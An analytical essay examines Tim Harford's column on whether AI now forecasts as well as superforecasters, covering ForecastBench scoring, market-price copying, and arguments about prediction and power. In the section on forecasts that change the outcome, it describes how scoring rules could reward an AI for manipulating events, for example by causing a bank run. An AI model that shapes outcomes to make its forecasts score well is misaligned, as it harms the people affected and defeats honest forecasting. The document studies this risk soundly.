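The index isn't the percentage of questions that a forecaster gets right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't favours the correct outcome every time, but scores only 51. Superforecasters also aren't necessarily timid, though Harford's example could make them seem so. A forecaster who says 90% each time and is right nine times in ten has a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70, close to the superforecasters' score.

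The index is not a proper scoring rule, because forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by exaggerating their confidence. Kučinskas and colleagues first said it was one, but withdrew the claim after two readers objected. On a single question with a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster expects an index of 58, and one who says 100% expects 70. But ForecastBench averages the Brier scores across questions before taking the square root. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already close to honesty. The benchmark uses hundreds, so the flaw hardly affects Harford's figures.

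### Closer to chance or to perfection?

Harford writes that ordinary people and ordinary language models are "much closer to the dart-throwing primates than to forecasting perfection". This is right on the index, where the public's 62.8 is 12.8 points above the chimp and 37.2 below perfection. On the Brier score, the public is only slightly closer to the chimp. Its 0.138 is 0.112 better than the chimp's 0.25 and 0.138 worse than a perfect score of zero.

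He doesn't say this about superforecasters, and whether they are closer to the chimp or to perfection depends on the scale. On the index, they are closer to the chimp (18.9 points away) than to perfection (31.1). On the Brier score, they are closer to perfection (0.097 away) than to the chimp (0.153). The answer differs between the two scales for anyone who scores between about 64.6 and 75 on the index. In October 2025, before the institute adopted the index, Bastani and colleagues wrote that superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always saying 50%. On the index, the same result would have been 43%.

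Both scales are valid, but taking a square root can move the halfway point, so "halfway to perfection" has no fixed meaning. The remark depends on the choice of index as well as on the forecasters' accuracy.

Perfection is also the wrong target if events are uncertain. Suppose a forecaster knows that every event on a list has exactly a 70% chance of happening. Nobody could do better than to say 70% each time, and the expected Brier score is

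0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

which gives an index of about 54. This forecaster knows everything there is to know about the chances and still scores only four points more than the chimp. If the chances were all 90%, the best possible score would be about 70. Superforecasters' 68.9 would then be almost as good as anyone could get.

Nobody knows the true chances of the events on ForecastBench, so nobody knows how far above 68.9 a forecaster could score. In *The Copier Line*, the forum user Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts from the benchmark and found that about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so some outcomes are close to settled. A score of 68.9 on those questions alone would be poor.

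### The parity report of July 2026

Harford's statement that the best AI now seems indistinguishable from superforecasters follows the institute's report from two months earlier, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, was not significantly less accurate than the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16).

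As with the Pros and bots on Metaculus, that doesn't prove they are equal. Karger and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters' original score, or about 66 to 72 on the index. Harford's two top scores differ by 0.1 points, much less than the width of that interval.

AI did better on dataset questions first, matching the superforecasters in May. By July, 17 AI entries were ahead of them on a preliminary ranking that covers only dataset questions. Such leads don't always last, as four Google DeepMind models were ahead on that ranking in March, but three of them had fallen behind by mid-April.

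The institute gave more weight to the market questions, which often need judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too, the first AI system to do so. In August it scored 76.6 on them, and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

This happened sooner than the institute's trend lines suggested. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, and in March 2026 the new index moved the projected date back to May 2027. In a survey published in February 2026, superforecasters gave 2028 as their median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench, experts gave 2030 and the public gave 2033. Those forecasts may still be right, because beating the superforecasters is harder than matching them.

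The best AI entry also benefits from selection. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who noted that, with enough attempts, some system will pass the superforecasters by chance. By August, Dominus could test 527 sets of forecasts, only one of which came from the superforecasters. This is a good reason to distrust a one-point lead, but a weaker reason to distrust the near-tie, since systems from three companies were all close.

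### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows many of its models a market price that is usually about ten days old. GPT-4.5, the highest-ranked language model in October 2025, had mostly copied these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained after the July report that nobody had checked whether the new leading models were doing the same.

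Dominus then calculated how a system that only copied market prices would score on market questions. It would earn an index of 70.9 by submitting the price given in the prompt, or 72.3 by looking up the price on the due date. Cassi scored 76.6, well above both, so copying alone can't explain its score. Cassi may still start from the price and adjust it, but some superforecasters did that too. Their questions also included the price, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

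Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the due-date price and would have done better to copy it. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. Dominus makes an exception for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is weak for Cassi, since the institute had singled it out for leading on largely the same results.

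Market prices also complicate Harford's comparison of ordinary people with ordinary language models. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the market price. On market questions, their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, the latter little better than always saying 50%. Harford doesn't say which kind scored "over 61". If those models didn't have the price, people who did had an advantage over them. Bastani and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that many models had overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

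### Different questions in 2024 and 2026

Harford's main caveat is that AI systems are now answering different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024. He contrasts a question about whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of October with one about whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030. Someone who gives the first a 1% chance scores 99 on the index if it doesn't happen. If the true chance for the second is 75%, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which corresponds to 57 on the index. Without a correction, an easier set of questions could make a mediocre forecaster look brilliant.

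The institute does correct for difficulty. On market questions, it uses the market's own error as the measure of how hard a question was:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score + average market Brier score over all questions

By August, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830, which beat the market's 0.1003 by 0.0173. Their questions were harder than average, so the adjustment gives them credit by subtracting that margin from 0.0769, the average market score over all questions. Their adjusted score was 0.0596, or 75.6 on the index, compared with 71.2 without the adjustment.

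Dominus found that a forecaster's advantage over the market depends on how hard the questions are, although this method assumes it doesn't. The average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, perhaps because the price carries the least information there. But the superforecasters didn't benefit from their mix of questions. Correcting for it slightly increased their lead over the market, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

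So Harford's objection isn't very damaging for the market half of the benchmark. A bigger problem is the sample of only 57 questions. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' market score runs from about 73 to 80, so Cassi's one-point lead is almost meaningless. The adjustment may also be biased against AI. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same amount is harder now, and the adjustment doesn't account for that.

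The dataset half has no market price to use, so the institute fits a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters beat an older language model by 0.04 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats that same model by 0.04 on the 2026 questions. The method would rate the superforecasters and the new system as equal.

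That works only if the older model's skill stayed the same. Its knowledge gets more out of date every month, so the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. The comparison then has to run through a chain of models, each sharing questions with the next. As early as 2025, Bastani and colleagues wrote that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters and that their relative performance was "fully extrapolated". Every extra link can add error, and it is hard to tell in which direction.

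Time horizons differ as well. By September, a system that entered in May 2026 had dataset results only for forecasts up to 90 days ahead. The superforecasters' one-year forecasts had already come due by then, though their three-year forecasts won't until July 2027. Developers have also had two years to study the question templates, which were new to the superforecasters.

The adjustment has another odd effect. The superforecasters haven't made a new forecast since 2024, but their published score keeps falling.

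| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 71.5 | 68.2 |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| September 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 |

(The October figures are conversions from Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101.)

The fall was steeper on market questions, from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August. Dominus traced this to the last term in the formula. Newer questions were harder for the market, so the average market score rose by 37%, which lowered every forecaster's index. This means a score from March can't be compared with one from September, though scores from the same day can be compared. The right-hand column alone would make it seem that AI had barely improved in a year.

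The institute doesn't dispute Harford's caveat. His quotation about a "statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time" comes from its July report, in which it also promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026. That should largely fix the problem of different questions, at least for a while. Good Judgment objects that another one-off round would also go out of date. It wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts, a format that would suit the superforecasters whose work it sells. But a panel from 2024 also can't show how well people forecast with the AI tools of 2026.

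The best evidence for the near-tie comes from a separate test that doesn't have this flaw. Wilson found no significant difference between Metaculus's Pros and the best bots on the same questions in summer 2026.

### Interest-rate decisions

Early in the column, Harford asks whether AI systems beat the market at forecasting interest-rate decisions, and answers, "No, although they're no worse." He gives no source, but he is probably referring to a test that his own newspaper, the Financial Times, ran in July 2026 and that Good Judgment summarized. The Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system with the market on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. The newspaper found no advantage for the AI, but wrote that it "at least does not perform worse".

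The AI kept up with the market by using the market's own forecasts. In its explanation for the April 2026 decision, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, it named two such trackers as its starting points, Polymarket and a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. A tie is about what one would expect from a system that works this way, so it is little evidence of whether the AI understands the Federal Reserve.

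Harford leaves out the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports an earlier Financial Times finding that they were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024–2025. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the finding covers 16 decisions at most.

One of those decisions shows how small the differences can be. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI dipped below 90% before catching up. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, and the superforecasters' was zero. A single wrong forecast at 100% would have cancelled out the gains from about 156 such wins.

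The AI's forecasts were also backtests, made after the decisions were known, while the superforecasters had made theirs in advance. The newspaper did take precautions against the decisions leaking into the AI's forecasts.

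## Tim Harford on whether people should let AI forecast for them

A new round of human forecasts could settle most of Harford's doubts about ForecastBench. He also makes two arguments that better data wouldn't affect. One is that forecasts can change what happens, which he finds "not wholly reassuring" when the world's most powerful companies control the systems. The other is that people miss the benefit of working out a forecast themselves if a machine does it for them.

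He overstates the companies' control a little, since start-ups and hobbyists built many of the best bots. But these bots generally depend on language models from larger companies, which could change a model or cut off access.

### Carissa Véliz on prediction and power

Harford supports the first argument with a quotation from Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026). She says the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there.

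Véliz starts from the claim that there are no facts about the future, so a prediction is at best an educated guess. But predictions sound like descriptions, and people tend to accept them as such if the speaker is rich or successful. In *Prophecy* (2026), a University of Oxford podcast interview, she gives the example of a technology executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything. The executive is selling AI, and if enough listeners believe the prediction and buy it, the prediction comes true.

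A prediction can have power without being any good. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz retells a story about King Louis XI, whose astrologer had correctly predicted a lady's death. The alarmed king planned to signal his servants to throw the astrologer out of a window, but first asked him how long he would live. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king never gave the signal.

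Her most worrying modern example is hiring. If an algorithm rates an applicant as a poor prospect and other employers use the same algorithm or a very similar one, nobody hires the applicant, and the company that sells the algorithm can count the case as a success. In a hypothetical case where five employers judge an applicant independently and each has a 30% chance of making an offer, the applicant has an 83% chance of getting at least one. If all five follow the same algorithm, the chance is 30%.

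Véliz also claims that when predictions about people get more accurate, it is because someone is determining what those people will do. That is too strong, because training and teamwork made the Good Judgment Project's volunteers more accurate even though they had no power over the events they forecast. The remark Harford quotes is also about certainty, and someone who gives an event a 70% chance isn't certain.

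Her practical proposals are more modest. She accepts weather forecasts and predictions about whole populations, such as those used in public health. She objects to predictions about individuals, especially when they are used to decide who gets a job or how a court treats someone. Few questions in the Metaculus Cup are of that kind.

She also advises people to worry less about the future and enjoy the present. Martin Cohen objects in his review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), that conservationists, and charities that protect indigenous peoples, have to care about possible futures and about power. This is a good objection to her advice, but it doesn't address Harford's worry about who controls the forecasts.

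### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

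*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The table applies this formula and adds the Brier score that the forecaster should expect.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 71.8% | 0.203 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

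A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be exactly right if the newspaper published it. Accuracy therefore gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, although the difference would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

In this example, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by saying 100%, which makes a run almost certain. The forecaster also does best under the log score by causing a run, with a forecast of about 97%. If a developer trained an AI purely to score well on questions like this one, the training would reward it for starting bank runs, even if nobody intended that.

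The usual proof that honest forecasts score best doesn't apply here because it assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event's true chance. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring makes this assumption, and that a 1956 paper stated it explicitly. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

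Self-defeating forecasts create the opposite problem. Suppose a hospital has a 60% chance of running out of beds if nobody warns it, and every ten percentage points of published risk prompts preparation that lowers the real risk by five. A forecaster who publishes 60% brings the risk down to 30%, and then looks too gloomy. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 40%. A forecaster who publishes 100% cuts the risk to 10%, which helps the patients most, but should expect a terrible Brier score of 0.90.

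Véliz's example of a self-defeating forecast is Muhammad Ali's prediction that his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier would be "no contest". She says this motivated Frazier to fight harder than ever, and Frazier won. (Ali might have lost anyway.)

### When public scoring limits the danger

Public scoring works well if the forecast has little or no effect on the event, because a company that distorts its forecasts to suit its own interests then scores worse on average. Publishing 50% when the honest forecast is 30% adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, which is about the size of the gap between the public and the superforecasters on ForecastBench. A company that did this on every question would soon have a visibly worse record.

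But if it did so on one question in 300, its average would rise by about 0.0001, and nobody would notice. That one question might be about a war, or about the company's own product. So a good record is evidence that a company usually forecasts honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is honest.

Having several rival forecasters helps, because readers can see when one differs from the rest, and no single forecast has as much influence. Rivals that all use the same language model could still make the same mistake. Oesterheld and colleagues found that prediction markets also tend to settle on a number that stays accurate, or nearly so, after people have seen it, but in the bank example that number could be 90%.

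Better scoring rules can solve part of the problem. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the event. They also proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Forecasters can also be asked for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take, but these conditional forecasts are harder to score.

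Scoring doesn't help if a forecast stays private, or if it prevents the evidence against it from appearing. Applicants whom every employer rejects can't prove the algorithm wrong. Large bets on an outcome can also give people a reason to interfere with it. Véliz mentions strangers who threatened a journalist in 2026 to make him change his report of an Israeli missile strike so they would win a $900,000 bet on a prediction market.

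### What people gain from making forecasts

Harford compares AI forecasting to having a language model write an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person who typed the prompt has missed the experience of thinking it through while drafting and redrafting.

The comparison works better for some forecasts than for others. Teachers set essays mainly for the student's benefit, and hardly anyone needs the essay afterwards, but a shop manager who asks how many umbrellas to order wants the number itself.

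Scenario planning is more like the student's essay. Experts and decision makers work out several possible futures and discuss them, often without giving any a probability. Harford thinks much of the value comes from getting these people to consider hard questions together in a structured way. An AI could write the scenarios in a few minutes, but the people who have to act together would not have discussed them.

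In 2018 Harford suggested another benefit, based on his own experience of these exercises. When a subject is contentious, people may find it easier to talk about possible futures than to argue about the present. This is plausible, though he offers no experiment to support it. Scenarios can also make forecasts less accurate, as they did when Tetlock's foxes divided Quebec's future into many detailed possibilities, so an exercise that gets managers talking may leave them with worse probability estimates.

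### The study of political polarisation

Harford's main evidence that forecasting is good for people is an experiment by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, which he describes in *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018). The psychologists recruited people for a months-long forecasting tournament, then randomly assigned some to take part and others to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the US would leave the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

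By the end, the forecasters had more moderate views on a range of policies and were less likely to assume that the other side was full of extremists.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a survey of forecasters, because open-minded people may be more likely to take up forecasting. But Harford doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, or say whether it lasted. His account therefore supports the claim that tournaments moderate people's views, but doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter.

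The design also doesn't show which part of a tournament was responsible. It could have been putting numbers on beliefs, finding out that some were wrong, or just following the news closely for months. Harford's explanation in the column is that good forecasts require an open mind and the ability to see the world as others do.

A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that reading other people's views is enough. In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, an undergraduate thesis for which Tetlock was an adviser, Chen (2023) analysed the forecasts of 518 ordinary people on climate, the economy and war. After making their own forecasts, participants read forecasts and reasons that supposedly came from teammates. Chen randomly assigned some people to read similar views and others to read diverse ones.

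The diverse views had no significant effect on accuracy. People who read them also felt less warmly towards conservatives than people who read similar views. The differences for liberals and moderates were in the same direction but weren't significant. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, since everyone in Chen's experiment made forecasts and the session lasted at most about 90 minutes. Any depolarising effect may well need months of practice and feedback.

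Harford ends the Arabic edition of the column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* (Harford, 2026), by writing that forecasting in good faith makes us better people, so we should think hard before handing it over entirely to machines. The experiment supports only the narrower claim about political moderation. As Harford noted in 2018, centrism isn't always a virtue, and someone who becomes less sure of a correct opinion hasn't obviously improved. Also, only people who take part benefit, and few of those who enter the Cup forecast regularly.

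### Most people never had a team of forecasters

Alexander points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. His AI forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, $5,000 would buy 625 forecasts, including forecasts for many versions of the same decision.

De Neufville thinks this could change what forecasting is for. A single probability is often of little use to someone making a decision, who also needs to know why the event is likely, what would make it more or less so, and how the alternatives compare. Human teams are usually too slow and expensive to answer all that. AI can answer in detail, so de Neufville expects that it could make forecasting "a tool everyone can use". (He has a commercial interest in this, but the difference in cost is real.)

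This is a good reply to Harford for most decisions, because hardly anyone was going to hold a tournament or a scenario exercise about them. A café owner who asks an AI whether to open a second café isn't giving up a valuable group discussion, and may even think harder than before by reading the AI's reasons and asking what would change its answer. Harford's argument is stronger when an organisation that used to hold such discussions cancels them because the AI's forecast is cheaper.

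Alexander also says it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, and lower prices won't fix that. Ministers might be more willing to act on a forecast they had helped make. That would support Harford, but neither writer offers evidence for it.

### People forecasting with AI

Harford warns only against handing over forecasting entirely, so one compromise is for people to forecast with AI's help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. The study didn't establish whether the assistant improved people's reasoning or just gave them a better number to copy.

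People also need to do better than the AI would alone, which is harder. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study that used 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. In the main part of the study, 78 participants worked in teams of three, and each person entered their own forecasts. Fourteen of the 26 teams could use a language model. Ming later sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked with the model.

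| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The 42 people who used AI averaged about 0.136, only a little better than those without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to check their own guesses would have done better by answering 50% to every question. This is discouraging because forecasting first and then consulting the AI sounds like a sensible way to keep the benefits Harford describes.

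Ming calls the results preliminary but "statistically robust". They warrant more caution than that, because the most successful group had only nine people and Ming hadn't assigned anyone to it. The questions also came from a public market, so some people may have got close to the market's accuracy by looking up its price.

The scores also look odd. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, but a Brier score is an average of squared numbers and can't be negative, so something had gone wrong in the data or the calculation. The published margin of error for the people without AI implies that their scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.009. Someone who says 80% every time and is right 82% of the time would have nearly the same average score as that group, but over ten questions luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.07. The study justifies little beyond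 running a better one, which Ming is planning.

Field studies in business give mixed results too. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large experiment on retail demand in which AI alone forecast best over short, highly uncertain periods, while human involvement improved accuracy over longer, more stable ones. In another study, AI help made a bakery's forecasts of next-day sales more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, which suggests that more accurate forecasts don't always lead to better business decisions.

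AI advice can also make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose ten people make independent errors, each with an average squared error of 1. The error of their average forecast is 0.1. If they all consult the same AI, and it cuts each person's error to 0.6 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average rises to 0.33. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites work by Fügener and colleagues that demonstrated this kind of harm to the wisdom of crowds.

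*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that language models make correlated forecasting errors, but no sign yet that these errors have spread to Metaculus's human forecasters. The study didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, and experienced forecasters who care about calibration may be unusually resistant to adopting its errors.

There is much less evidence on whether relying on AI makes people worse at forecasting without it. In Ming's pilot, brain recordings suggested that people who adopted the AI's answers made less mental effort than people without AI. But the recordings covered only seven volunteers, and it is disputed whether the signal measures effort. Making less effort during a task also doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. A proper test would randomly assign people to forecast with or without AI for several months, then compare how well the two groups forecast without it.

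Ming gave another 30 people a chatbot that asked questions but didn't give answers. Of these people, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of the other AI users. Harford wants to preserve this sort of practice. They hated the chatbot, rating it one or two out of ten.

### Which decisions the arguments apply to

Neither argument matters much for a routine business estimate. A bakery's private forecast of tomorrow's bread sales has little effect on how many customers want bread, and the owner finds out the next day whether it was right. Staff who have made the same estimate a thousand times probably won't learn much from making it again. The bakery can let an AI make the forecast, as long as someone watches sales and profits.

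The argument about power applies to published forecasts of events that depend on what readers believe, such as bank runs, shortages and some elections, so it matters who makes these forecasts and whether they have independent rivals. The argument applies even more to decisions about individuals, such as hiring and sentencing, where an algorithm may have an accurate record only because people acted on its predictions.

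The argument about process is strongest when the people making a decision also have to carry it out together and adapt when things go wrong. When a government plans for a pandemic, it is probably worth bringing ministers, doctors and hospital managers together, even if an AI could produce better probabilities in five minutes.

If a cabinet deciding whether to go to war believes a forecast that a neighbour will attack, it may mobilise its army and so provoke the attack. The cabinet would probably keep the forecast secret, so it couldn't be scored publicly. The cabinet would also need to know what would happen under each course of action, and there is no good evidence that AI matches the best human forecasters on such questions. AI could still be very useful for finding evidence and possibilities that the ministers had missed. A crisis might leave only hours to decide, so the cabinet would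 need to have held a scenario exercise beforehand.
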